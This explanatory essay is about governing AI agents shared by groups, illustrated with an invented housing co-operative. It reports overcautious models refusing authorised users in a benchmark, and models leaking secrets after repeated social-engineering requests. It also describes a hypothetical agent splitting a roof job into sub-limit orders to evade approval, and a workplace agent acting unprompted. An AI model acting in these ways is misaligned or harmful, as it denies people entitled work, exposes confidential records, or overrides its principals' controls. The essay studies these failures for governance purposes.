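Software usually checks access when an agent retrieves a record. In *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (2026), Kolhe argues that this check leaves out the people who will read the result. Kolhe retells a scenario from the OpenID Foundation, which develops digital identity standards. A chief financial officer puts an agent in a Slack channel, where it works with her permissions. A junior analyst asks about the pay budget, and the agent replies with the chief executive's salary. The foundation's paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), recommends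 keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who will see its output.

Kolhe proposes that the agent retrieve only what every recipient is allowed to see, so that the salary never reaches the model. This is safer than filtering the answer, since a model can't leak what it hasn't read, but it would stop the co-operative's agent from ordering the grab rail. Kolhe works on AI agents at Okta, which sells identity software. The essay's evidence is weaker than its argument. It cites four serious security flaws from 2025 as examples of unchecked output. In three, attackers could send data to addresses outside the organisation, and in the fourth they could impersonate a user. None involves a colleague reading something they shouldn't in a shared channel.

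Permission checks alone can't keep records confidential if the agent has to read them and also post in a shared place. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor which ignores the content and quantity of messages can't prevent leaks to a destination where the agent may post and outsiders can read. The co-operative's group chat is such a destination for confidential records, so something has to examine what the agent posts there.

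That check has to account for everyone who can read the message, including members who join later and read earlier messages, and for what each of them may see. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) defines a leak partly by what each recipient may see, because a value that one recipient may see can be forbidden to another. The check also has to track which records an answer came from, because a filter that looks for names and sums would miss "the people above the bike shed are behind again".

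Confidentiality also depends on what the agent has already said, because totals that are harmless separately can reveal a private figure when combined. If the agent tells the chat that the whole building owes €4,300, and later that the lower floors owe €3,100, everyone can work out that the only flat on the top floor owes €1,200.

Claude Tag uses a simpler check. Before Claude posts results from a member's own tools, it looks for sensitive content such as passwords, pay and health information, and holds anything it flags until that member has reviewed it. Anthropic calls the check "a screen, not a guarantee" and says it doesn't consider whether others in the channel have the same access. It could therefore hold back results that everyone in the channel is allowed to read, or post results that some of them are not. Members can choose to review every result instead. The treasurer would then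 see the list of arrears before it was posted, but he would have to remember who else reads the channel.

### How well models keep secrets

Without an outside check, confidentiality depends on the model. The access-control test in Muses-Bench, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, measures how well models maintain it. In each of the test's 216 scenarios, the model guards a restricted resource, such as a salary database, and receives a list of the people who may see it. Simulated users then request access over several rounds. Some claim authority they don't have, invent an emergency or play a role.

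The privacy score is the share of unauthorised people who get neither protected information nor access from the model. The utility score is the share of authorised people who get what they asked for. A high privacy score means little by itself. If five members without access and two board members with access ask for the arrears, and the agent refuses all seven, it scores 100% for privacy and 0% for utility.

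| Model | Privacy (%) | Utility (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing, but it failed to serve about two in five authorised people. A treasurer it failed to serve would probably keep his own copy of the arrears in a spreadsheet, where the agent's rules don't protect it. GLM-5.3 shows that a model can do well at both preventing leaks and serving authorised people.

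A follow-up test suggests that GPT-5.2's perfect privacy score came more from caution than from telling authorised people apart from unauthorised ones. When Yang and colleagues reran the scenarios with only one person talking to the model at a time, it served 99.5% of authorised people, up from 60.3%, but its privacy score fell from 100% to 68.1%.

Models also protect private information less well as a conversation goes on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score, the share of unauthorised people it kept out, fell from 99.7% in the first round to 91.1% by the tenth. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by about 20 points over a conversation with several people, but by only 6.6 points in a one-to-one conversation with the same attacker. In one transcript, the older Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request and later revealed a secret session code, while still saying that it couldn't give access to the vault. A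 group that tests its agent with a single question will miss such failures. The co-operative should have someone ask for the same record ten times, with a new excuse each time.

The benchmark scores each reply according to the person it is addressed to and doesn't count what bystanders could read, so a model with perfect scores might still post the arrears in the group chat.

Fan and colleagues enforced the access rules with code outside the model and report a privacy score of 100% for all four models they tested. Utility in the longest conversations rose from 59.7% to 98.9% with a DeepSeek model, but from 25.7% to only 58.9% with an OpenAI model. A model may therefore still refuse people's requests even when code prevents leaks.

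The perfect privacy scores are less impressive than they look, because the test checks for the same strings of text that the system blocks. If a reply contains a protected string that the recipient has no right to see, the system stops it before the test could count it as a leak. Matching exact strings works well for passwords, but in the co-operative it would stop "€1,200" and let through "about twelve hundred".

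### Shared memory

An agent can save a note from a private conversation and later reveal it to people who weren't there. Suppose the treasurer discusses flat 12's arrears in the board's private channel, and the agent notes that flat 12 pays late. If the note goes into common memory, the agent may mention it months later, when a member asks in the group chat who might share the cost of a bike shed. The permissions on the rent ledger don't prevent this, because the agent is reading its own note, not the ledger. Each note should therefore keep the restrictions of the records it came from.

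Claude Tag keeps its notes by channel, not by person. Claude can also save notes from public channels for use throughout the workspace, including in private channels. If the co-operative used it, Claude could learn in a public channel that the lift engineer needs two days' notice and use that in the board's private channel, while the board's own notes would stay in the private channel. If a public channel becomes private, the workspace notes already saved from it remain shared until an owner deletes them.

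Anyone in a channel can ask Claude to correct or delete the channel's notes. This makes it quick to fix an outdated phone number, but a member could also tell Claude to remember that the treasurer approves all her repairs. The agent should take permissions only from the access settings and the charter, never from memory. A history of changes would also help. PromptQL says its bot keeps its memory as a wiki with a revision history and notifies people when a page they follow changes.

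The invented co-operative could use these rules:

| What the agent learns | Where it keeps it | Who may correct or delete it | When the person leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the building, such as where the stopcock is | Common memory | Any member; the manager can undo changes | It stays |
| A member's needs, such as working nights | Notes that only this member and the manager can see | That member | The agent deletes it once her repairs are finished |
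| Arrears and medical adaptations | The original records only, never memory | Whoever keeps the records | The co-operative's rules for those records apply |
| A standing request, such as "ring me before sending anyone" | Common memory, with the person's name and the date | That person or the manager | The manager renews or deletes it |

Deleting a message or an account may not delete what an agent has kept from it. According to Anthropic's *data lifecycle*, deleting a message in Slack doesn't remove it from Claude's transcript of the conversation. During the product's public beta, Anthropic keeps transcripts and notes until somebody takes one of several specific steps, and no setting deletes the transcript of a single thread. On its Team and Enterprise plans, the notes from a member's private conversations with Claude remain after her Claude account is deleted. Deleting a bot in Grok Bot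 can instead remove too much, because it also erases the shared facts that the bot saved for the user's other bots, according to xAI's *Use Grok Bot*.

When somebody leaves, the group has to end their access as well as deal with what the agent remembers about them. PromptQL claims that deactivating someone in the company's directory instantly revokes their access everywhere. But *Identity Management for Agentic AI* says that an agent may already have passed a permission on to other agents, and that there is no reliable way to cancel all the copies at once. It suggests limiting how many operations a permission allows, to reduce the damage if the cancellation arrives late.

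A permission can also end in the middle of a job. If the treasurer resigns at noon while the agent is preparing his arrears report, the access check it made at nine is out of date. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that such a change interrupt the work. The co-operative's agent should check the treasurer's access again just before it sends the report and, if he no longer has access, send it to his successor.

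## Establishing who answers for the agent's actions

If the invented co-operative's agent sends its arrears report to a treasurer who resigned at noon, members will ask who is responsible. They may want to know what caused the disclosure, who deserves blame, who owes them an explanation, or who must pay compensation, and the answers can differ. The agent caused the disclosure by sending the report, but it can't pay anyone. The manager should have removed the treasurer's access, so she deserves blame if she forgot, though not if she was in hospital that day. The chairwoman owes members an explanation because she speaks for the board, even if she had never heard of the report. If the law entitles the neighbours in arrears to damages, they would normally claim them from the co-operative.

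People who can't find a culprit may also stop looking for an explanation or for someone to pay for the damage. Two well-known arguments suggest that people will often fail to find a culprit when an AI agent causes harm.

### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Applied to a shared agent, the argument runs:

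1. People are to blame for an outcome only if they contributed to it and could reasonably have foreseen and avoided it.
2. Many people contribute to what a shared agent does, including the vendor's engineers, the builder and whoever gave the instruction.
3. Each of them may have had too little knowledge or control to foresee and avoid the outcome.
4. So an agent can do something seriously wrong without anyone being to blame.

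In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) finds the same problem among the companies that design AI agents, those that provide them and their users. Kolt also cites other researchers' suggestion that companies may involve many hands on purpose, because a long supply chain makes it harder to hold any one of them to account.

Thompson wanted to judge each official by what that person did, knew and could have done, rather than conclude that nobody is responsible. He didn't accept that people are excused just because somebody else would have done the same. The third premise is also weaker than it looks, because people can be to blame for their own ignorance. If the co-operative's manager deletes the vendor's update notices unread, not knowing about an update doesn't excuse her.

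A person's blame does not shrink because others are also to blame. If a manager and a board member each promised to check an order and neither did, each is fully to blame for breaking their promise.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made a different argument in 2004, which would apply even to a baker who built, owned and used an agent on her own:

1. The maker or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does only if they can predict its behaviour.
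2. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither of them is able to predict.
3. So neither is responsible for that behaviour.
4. The machine can't be responsible either, so nobody is.

Matthias thought society must either give up such machines, an option he considered unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

The first premise is the easiest to attack. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) denies that unpredictability alone excuses manufacturers and operators. People can often predict how frequently something will go wrong without knowing when. The co-operative's manager can't tell which repair requests the agent will misjudge, but she can expect a few mistakes each year and limit the damage from each one.

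List still thinks that gaps in responsibility are possible. Everyone involved may take proper care, and the agent may still do something a human would be blamed for. One response is to accept this and treat the harm like storm damage. Another, which List suggests for systems that can't be responsible themselves, is strict liability. The owner or operator then pays for any harm, even if they did nothing wrong. Food producers already face rules of this kind. Strict liability doesn't give the victim anyone to blame, but it does provide compensation, and it gives the operator a reason to buy insurance and use a safer agent.

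An anonymous reviewer of List's article proposed a further option. Negligence law judges conduct by an objective standard, so a court could make the owner pay if the AI agent acted unreasonably while serving the owner's purposes, even if nobody showed that the agent understood right and wrong.

### Holding the organisation responsible

Some philosophers fill such gaps by holding the organisation itself responsible. List retells Philip Pettit's example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List argues that treating the company as responsible could have closed the gap.

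He doesn't think that an organisation is responsible just because that would be convenient. It must meet three conditions:

- It can judge which of its options are right or wrong, and act on those judgements.
- It has, or can reasonably get, the information it needs to make them.
- It has control over which option it takes.

The hypothetical co-operative plausibly meets all three, while a crowd waiting for a bus meets none. The co-operative's members can challenge a decision with reasons, the board can change it, and any board member can stop the agent.

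List sees a close parallel between companies and AI systems, since both can pursue goals and act on information. He suggests treating organisations as a kind of AI that runs on people instead of chips. He therefore sees no reason in principle why an AI system couldn't meet the same conditions, though in 2021 he thought existing systems fell well short. Today's models discuss ethics fluently, but that doesn't show they can reliably act on their conclusions. Other philosophers, including Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, whom List cites, argue that neither robots nor organisations can be morally responsible.

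Unlike an organisation, which can act only when some of its members do, a shared AI agent can place an order while everyone is asleep. Members may therefore know less about what their agent has done than about what their colleagues have done.

Holding the organisation responsible doesn't excuse its members. List thinks they share responsibility to the extent that they carried out the action knowingly and freely, authorised it, or designed the organisation that produced it. For an AI system, he similarly lists operators, owners and designers. In the co-operative, the manager built the agent, the board authorises large repairs, and the members adopted the charter. A member who joined last week did none of this, although her monthly charges may help pay for the agent's mistakes.

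The design of a decision procedure can matter even when nobody wanted the result. For example, the board voted separately on whether the gutter repair was urgent and whether it was affordable, which led to a repair that two of the three members opposed. Those two had accepted the procedure, so they should help explain why it produced the repair order.

### What agency law offers

In the common law of agency, an agent agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of this law, says that a computer program can't be an agent or a principal and is "at present" an instrument of whoever uses it. Some scholars disagree, but Kolt leaves that dispute aside and uses agency law to think about AI agents without claiming that courts should apply it to them directly.

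**Authority.** A human agent must follow lawful instructions and stay within the authority the principal gave. Because instructions are never complete, the agent must also interpret them reasonably and sometimes ask what the principal meant. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, who observed that people who hold power for others are allowed to do less with it than they are able to. The co-operative's agent is technically able to spend its whole €120,000 budget on marble for the hallway, but that doesn't give it the authority to do so.

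**Loyalty.** A human agent must act for the principal's benefit and must not secretly profit from a deal, help the other side, or use the principal's confidential information for someone else. An AI agent may have no interests of its own and still fall short of this standard, for example by using confidential information to train a new model for its vendor. Kolt notes that profit-making companies develop the most advanced agents, and that these agents aren't loyal to their users by default.

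The co-operative's treasurer and manager both speak for a single principal, the co-operative, and are not "coprincipals", people who jointly appoint one agent. The agent should therefore be loyal to the co-operative. If the manager tells it to hide a cheaper quote from the board, the agent should refuse, even though she built it.

**Delegation.** A human agent may generally pass work to a subagent only if the principal seems to have consented, or in an emergency when the principal cannot be reached. AI agents can create or call on other agents in seconds. Kolt asks whether a subagent should report only to the agent that appointed it or also to the human principal. Reporting to both is safer for the co-operative, because otherwise the board would depend on its agent's summary of what another agent had done.

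The comparison with a human agent fails when something goes wrong. A principal can cut a human agent's pay, and a court can order the agent to pay damages. An AI agent has no money to lose, and Kolt adds that its failures often come from a lack of competence, which the threat of a penalty can't fix. A human agent must also share the important facts they know with the principal, but researchers can't yet reliably establish what an AI model "knows".

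Applying agency law too literally could reward carelessness. Principals' liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much they control the agent. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that the operators of an AI program could then avoid liability by failing to control it. Kolt prefers to ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. He also sees promise in the rule that principals are liable if they were negligent in selecting, training or supervising an agent. But that rule normally covers only harm they could have foreseen, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict.

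### What outsiders may rely on

A roofer who gets an order from the co-operative's agent can't read the charter, so he can't know that the board should have approved the job. In disputes about human agents, the law often protects people like him through the idea of apparent authority. A principal is bound if something it said or did led an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. The outsider can't rely on the agent's word alone. But if the co-operative has paid for 15 repairs that its agent ordered from the same email address, its own conduct suggests that the sixteenth order is genuine.

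A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result by different reasoning in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him that he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of his ticket being issued, even if he had already travelled. It also linked to a page where the airline ruled out reductions after travel. He bought tickets and applied afterwards, but Air Canada refused.

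Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also said Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't.

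The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, not apparent authority. It found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that the customer had reasonably relied on what the chatbot told him. It awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

It handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The case was also about wrong information, whereas a shared agent may place orders. But the reasoning would apply if the invented co-operative's agent wrongly told a member that the co-operative pays for broken windows, and she hired a glazier because of it. The co-operative would have trouble arguing that she should have checked the answer against the charter.

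### An owner that outsiders can find

Moffatt knew whose chatbot he was using. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a case in which nobody can tell who runs the agent responsible. A man lets an AI agent speed up his home internet. It makes 17 copies of itself, which work with agents from several other companies. Three months later, federal agents tell him that his network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the change.

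Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification links an AI system's action to a human who may have to answer for it. "Thick" identification picks out the AI agent itself, as something with reasonably stable goals, so that the law can penalise it directly. They think penalising humans won't be enough, because owners can't watch every decision. They argue by analogy that if a Walmart employee committed murder, it would be absurd if the law could punish only the company.

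One proposal is a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which AI systems would run and humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they are. Every action would need a digital certificate unique to that A-corp, so a victim could trace the action to the A-corp and then to its owners. The A-corp would use its own property to pay for harm it caused, and the owners might also be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

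An A-corp would also continue to exist when its parts change, just as a company can continue after all its founders leave. If the agent's model were updated, a roofer's claim wouldn't depend on whether it was still the "same" agent.

The thick part of the proposal is more speculative. Arbel and colleagues expect the AI systems that run an A-corp to avoid causing harm because damages would use up money and computing power they need for their goals. This assumes that the systems have lasting goals and respond to such losses. If they do, Oliver's objection, which Kolt also quotes, becomes serious: a program that cares about its own resources has a conflict of interest whenever it works for somebody else. If they don't, the threat of damages won't influence them, although badly run A-corps might still go bankrupt.

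The certificate could also leave some outsiders worse off. Under the proposal, an action without a certificate doesn't legally count as the A-corp's. A roofer who accepted an order without one might therefore lose a claim he would have today under apparent authority.

A small organisation can get most of the benefit of thin identification without a new law. The co-operative could have its agent put the co-operative's legal name, a human contact and an order number on everything it sends to outsiders. The agent could also tell them that orders above €1,000 are valid only with the board's written approval.

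### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority a "deployer". If the invented co-operative is in the EU, it is the deployer of its agent, and the vendor will usually be the "provider". Most of a deployer's duties apply only to high-risk systems. Under Article 26 of the Act, the deployer of such a system must:

- use it according to the provider's instructions;
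- assign human oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority and support they need;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if it may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and report serious incidents;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
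- tell people when the system makes or helps make certain decisions about them, and tell workers before using it in their workplace.

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. Kolt agrees oversight is necessary but doubts it is enough. He cites the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who see a basic difficulty in asking humans to check systems meant to outperform them.

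Whether a shared workplace agent is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, not on how many people direct it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruiting people, deciding on promotion or dismissal, evaluating workers' performance, and allocating tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. An agent that ranks applicants for the caretaker's job would be high-risk, but one that only schedules the interviews probably would not be, because the Act exempts some narrow procedural and preparatory tasks. This exemption never applies if the system profiles people. The list also includes checking whether a prospective tenant is creditworthy, but not ordering a roof repair.

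An organisation can therefore change its legal position by giving an agent one more task. If the co-operative ranks job applicants with a general-purpose agent that the vendor didn't intend for high-risk use, the co-operative may become the provider and take on the provider's heavier duties.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and the later one covers AI in regulated products, such as the safety system of a lift. The Act leaves most questions about compensation to other laws, so complying with it wouldn't settle who pays for harm an agent causes.

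### The €18,000 roof

Suppose the invented co-operative's roof leaks in a quarter when money is short. The charter lets the treasurer freeze spending, and ordinary software blocks any order above €1,000 that the board hasn't approved.

On Monday the treasurer writes in the board's private channel that there will be no repairs until the end of the quarter, except in emergencies. On Tuesday night the vendor updates the agent's model. On Wednesday the manager, who can't read the board's channel, asks the agent to get the roof repaired before the weekend. The agent gets a quote for €18,000, divides the job into 20 sections and sends the roofer 20 orders of €900 each. The software approves them all. By the time the treasurer notices on Friday, the roofer has finished eight sections.

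To find out what happened, the board needs these log entries:

| Log entry | What it could show about the roof |
|---|---|
| Each instruction in its original words, with the account, channel and time | The freeze came before the manager's request, in a channel she couldn't read |
| Each person's role and rights at the time | The manager could propose a large repair but not approve it |
| The charter and standing instructions in force, and who last changed them | Whether the €1,000 limit applied to each order or to the whole job |
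| The model version behind each action | The agent placed the orders with the new model |
| The records and notes that the agent retrieved | Whether the model had seen the freeze |
| Each use of a tool, and the result | One quote for €18,000, then 20 orders of €900 |
| Each check and approval, including requests without an answer | The software checked only single orders, and nobody asked the board |
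| Messages to and from outsiders | Whether the roofer knew about the limit or suggested splitting the job |
| Attempts to cancel orders or stop the agent | When the treasurer stepped in, and how much work was left |

List mentions a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", which would continuously record a robot's sensor data and internal state, like a flight recorder. The co-operative's log should likewise record events as they happen. If the board asks the agent on Friday why it split the job, the agent will give a plausible answer, but that answer may be wrong. Kolt warns that even the reasoning a model writes down while it works may not reflect how it reached its decision.

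The agent shouldn't be the one to record who said what, either. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants built around one user that came to involve other people. It identifies 118 distinct risks, 94 of them supported by the studies' own empirical evidence. Assistants confused speakers, merged the beliefs of several participants, and linked one person's history to another. In one case, two people used the same application in separate sessions, but it stored their data together without distinguishing between them. The review included only studies that described an identifiable risk, so its counts don't show how common such errors are. But the errors are a good reason to take speakers' names from the chat service's account records.

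Incomplete records can make it look as if nobody is responsible when somebody is. If the log shows only that "the co-operative's agent" ordered the roof repair from a shared account, the board can't tell whether the manager, a member or a scheduled job started it. If the log doesn't show who owned the agent's configuration that week, the manager and her predecessor can each blame the other. And if the vendor holds the only copy, the board depends on a company that may be at fault. The co-operative should therefore export its logs regularly. It should also keep them for longer than six months, since a badly repaired roof may not leak until the second winter. To protect members' privacy, a log entry can refer to a confidential record without copying it.

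The board could test whether the update contributed to the orders by giving the old and new models the same messages 20 times each, with ordering switched off. If the old model never splits the job and the new one does so 14 times, the update probably contributed. This test only works if the vendor still offers the old model. The lack of a limit on the whole job was also a cause, because such a limit would have stopped the orders whichever model was running.

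The manager did nothing wrong by asking for a repair. She deserves some blame for a limit that applied only to single orders, because people have long split purchases to avoid approval rules. The board also deserves some if it tested the limit and missed this gap. The treasurer should have told the manager about the freeze. The vendor is more to blame if it changed the model without notice than if it sent a warning that nobody read. If the messages show that the roofer knew about the limit and proposed the split, he may deserve more blame than any of them.

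The board owes all 60 members an account of what happened, whoever was at fault. A board member who gave neither instruction should write it, perhaps within a week. The manager should explain the agent's settings to her, the treasurer should explain the freeze, and the vendor should say what it changed. The member under the leak also needs to know whether anyone will finish the roof.

The treasurer should suspend the agent and ask the roofer to pause and cover the open part of the roof. The finished sections cost €7,200, and the other 12 would cost €10,800. The board can then vote on whether to complete the job, as it should have at the start. To prevent a repeat, the board could apply the €1,000 limit to the combined cost of all orders for the same job, and let the treasurer freeze spending with a switch in the payment software instead of a message.

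**Liability.** The roofer's claim is against the co-operative, because the agent can't owe anyone money. He has a strong case for the eight finished sections. His claim for the rest depends on his contract and on whether he could reasonably believe the orders were valid, which would be hard to show if he helped split them. Whether the co-operative can recover anything from the manager or the vendor is a separate question, which depends on employment law and the vendor's contract. If that contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees and the agent costs €100 a month, the co-operative could recover at most €1,200 from the vendor.

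The co-operative's loss is also smaller than the bill, because it gets a repaired roof. If the board completes the job for €18,000 when a careful search would have found another roofer for €15,000, the loss is €3,000 plus the cost of paying earlier than planned. If nobody reimburses the €3,000, each of the 60 members loses €50, including any who voted against having an agent.

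## Introducing the agent and adjusting its autonomy

If the manager of the invented co-operative had still been confirming each of the agent's orders, she would have seen 20 orders for one roof before the roofer did. A group can limit such surprises by introducing its agent in steps:

1. Consult the people it will affect before signing a contract.
2. Run a trial with a few tasks, little freedom and an end date.
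3. Review the record of what the agent did, and ask people how it affected them.
4. Widen the agent's powers for tasks it does well and narrow them for tasks it does badly.
5. Keep a way to withdraw the agent, and test it during the trial, before anyone depends on the agent.

### What employers must tell or ask their workers

Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system in the workplace. It does not give workers the power to refuse the system. The duty applies from 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It would cover an agent that rated the co-operative's manager, but not one that only orders repairs.

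The German employers' confederation wants to abolish the duty, arguing in BDA's *AI at work* (2026) that it duplicates existing EU rules on informing employees. Trade unions think the Act is already too weak. It used to require organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it, but under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) organisations need only take measures to support staff in learning. ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* reports the European Trade Union Confederation's complaint that this change weakens one of the few parts of the Act that mention the workplace.

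German employees have stronger rights if they have a works council, a body they elect to represent them. The *Works Constitution Act* (2001) lets them elect one wherever an employer normally has at least five permanent employees who can vote, three of whom can also stand for election. A company with 60 voting employees would have a council of five.

The council's rights differ in strength:

- **Information and consultation.** The employer must tell the council about planned working procedures, including the use of AI, as Hugo Sinzheimer Institut's *Betriebsratsrechte beim Personalmanagement mit KI* (2025) sets out under section 90 of the Act.
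- **Expert advice.** The council may call in an outside expert where it needs one. When the employer introduces or uses AI, the law treats that need as given and the employer can't dispute it, according to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Fall 4*.
- **Co-determination.** Under section 87, the employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If they can't agree, a conciliation committee decides.

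In Germany, works councils will often have co-determination rights over a shared agent. CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI* explains that co-determination regularly applies to AI systems and to ordinary software with AI components, such as Microsoft's Copilot. *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), published by the employers' association Südwesttextil, accepts that even a theoretical ability to monitor staff is enough for co-determination to apply. An organisation may log who gave the agent each instruction, and when, to find out who caused a bad order, but the log also makes it possible to monitor staff and so gives the works council a say over the agent.

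The invented co-operative has one employee, so it would have no works council even in Germany, and its 60 members don't work for it. The board should still consult the members, the tenants, the plumbers who will get the agent's orders, and the manager, whose job will change. It should ask what they would like the agent to do, what the agent should never do, and which conversations it should stay out of.

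### Google's trial of Team Agent

People can sign a consent form and still feel that nobody asked them. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied Team Agent, which ran in more than 20 teams at Google for five months. It had its own account and worked in the teams' chats, documents and bug trackers. It answered requests and also acted unprompted, for example by filing bugs, arranging meetings or privately messaging people about their tone. Its use generated over 41,000 conversational turns, with more than 11,000 responses from the agent.

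Each person signed a consent agreement before the agent joined their team. A team administrator chose which folders and documents the agent could read by default, and individuals could share more with it. The agent could start private conversations only with people on a list. Anyone could add the tag "#NoAgent" to a message, document or bug to stop the agent from reading it. The software also blocked the agent from using its private conversations in group chats, and a team could remove the agent from a chat at any time.

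In June and July 2026, researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams for about 45 minutes each. Eleven of the interviewees were software engineers, and the rest were researchers and managers of programmes or products. They had used the agent for between one week and five months. The interviewers deliberately included both people who liked it and people who didn't.

One participant couldn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to private messages from the agent, despite the list. Qadri and colleagues conclude that such a control depends on how the administrator sets it up and explains it. Another participant felt the agent was "thrust upon us" and had little patience with its mistakes. People who felt their team had chosen the experiment were more forgiving. One of them compared the agent to a puppy they didn't trust yet.

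Many of the agent's mistakes came from not knowing unwritten rules. It treated every file in a shared folder as current, so it quoted old notes as if they were settled policy. It once left a string of comments on a document because different versions didn't match, and several developers lost part of their morning to the notifications. It tagged one team's vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. When a participant told colleagues that a poster was coming along well, the agent posted a link to the unfinished poster. Its author didn't want anyone to look at it yet, but permission checks wouldn't have prevented this, because the poster was already in the team's folder.

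Even an offer of help could cause trouble. When people were happily debating in a chat, the agent suggested a meeting, and somebody had to turn down a meeting that nobody wanted. One participant noticed that when the agent reacted to a call for help, colleagues stopped answering because they assumed that someone was dealing with it, even though the agent wasn't helping.

Participants also disagreed about what the agent should be allowed to do. An engineering lead told the agent in a team channel to stop talking. It wrote to him privately that it would prefer such feedback in private, and he was impressed enough to share the message. Another participant was "freaked" out when the agent privately criticised a colleague's sarcastic joke. Some thought only a human manager should comment on people's behaviour, but one manager thought an agent might usefully do so when no colleague dared to. The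 same message can please one member and alienate another, so a team can't settle such questions by finding the right personality for its agent.

Several people felt watched, and some moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to chats without the agent. This protects their privacy, but the agent then misses decisions it may need for its work, and its log is an incomplete record of what the team decided.

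Participants often said that the agent should earn its autonomy. One pointed out that a new junior colleague gets easy tasks first and more responsibility after doing them well. Another complained that the agent "hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space". One team kept the agent to low-stakes tasks in its own chat, where colleagues could correct it. But trust is harder to build gradually with an agent than with a person, because an agent's skill at one task is weaker evidence of its skill at another. A participant described agents that were great at debugging but got "all the social norms wrong".

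Some evidence suggests that starting too cautiously can be a mistake. The agent that Qadri and colleagues studied found a fault by a route that one participant thought no human would have tried. It also recovered a design document that had got lost in the chat after its author posted it a month earlier, and the team then approved the document. The researchers say that the agent's freedom to act unprompted led to both its greatest successes and its worst failures. They recommend granting that freedom gradually, but didn't compare teams that did so with teams that didn't.

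The study has other limits. All the participants worked for one technology company and belonged to teams that had adopted the agent, so the study left out people in teams that turned it down. It relied on what participants remembered and felt, and did not measure their work. The 17 participants were chosen for their variety, so the study can't show how common any problem was. Team Agent's developers are among the authors. Separate researchers at the company recruited the participants and analysed the interviews, while the developers saw only anonymised quotes and findings, and reviewed the finished paper. That reduces the risk of bias, though everyone involved had the same employer.

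### Five weeks with student teams

In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) report a more controlled study with 48 students on a university course. They randomly assigned 17 teams to one of two versions of an agent called Alex Ivy. Nine teams had a "cognitive" agent that questioned quick agreement and raised other points of view. The other eight had a "supportive" agent that encouraged quiet members and pointed out overlooked contributions. Both versions decided when to speak, but the software kept them to roughly 30% of the turns.

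Each week the teams solved a problem together in about ten minutes of chat. The researchers counted certain kinds of words in the chat, surveyed the students after each session and recorded their spoken reflections. The main analysis covers sessions one, two, four and five, because a technical fault affected session three.

Students rated the supportive agent less helpful than the other agent in every session. But teams with the supportive agent rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams did at first, and higher by the end. To test whether this was chance, the researchers randomly reshuffled the agent labels among the teams 10,000 times. Only about 1.5% of the reshuffles produced a pattern as strong. A group that judged the supportive agent after one session would probably have dropped it.

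It isn't clear that the agent caused the improvement. The students may have bonded over an agent that some called an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". Teams that rated their agent less helpful tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.64). No team worked without an agent, so the study can't show that either version was better than none. The researchers also changed both versions after the first session, and they describe their statistical tests as checks on a pattern they had already noticed in the same data.

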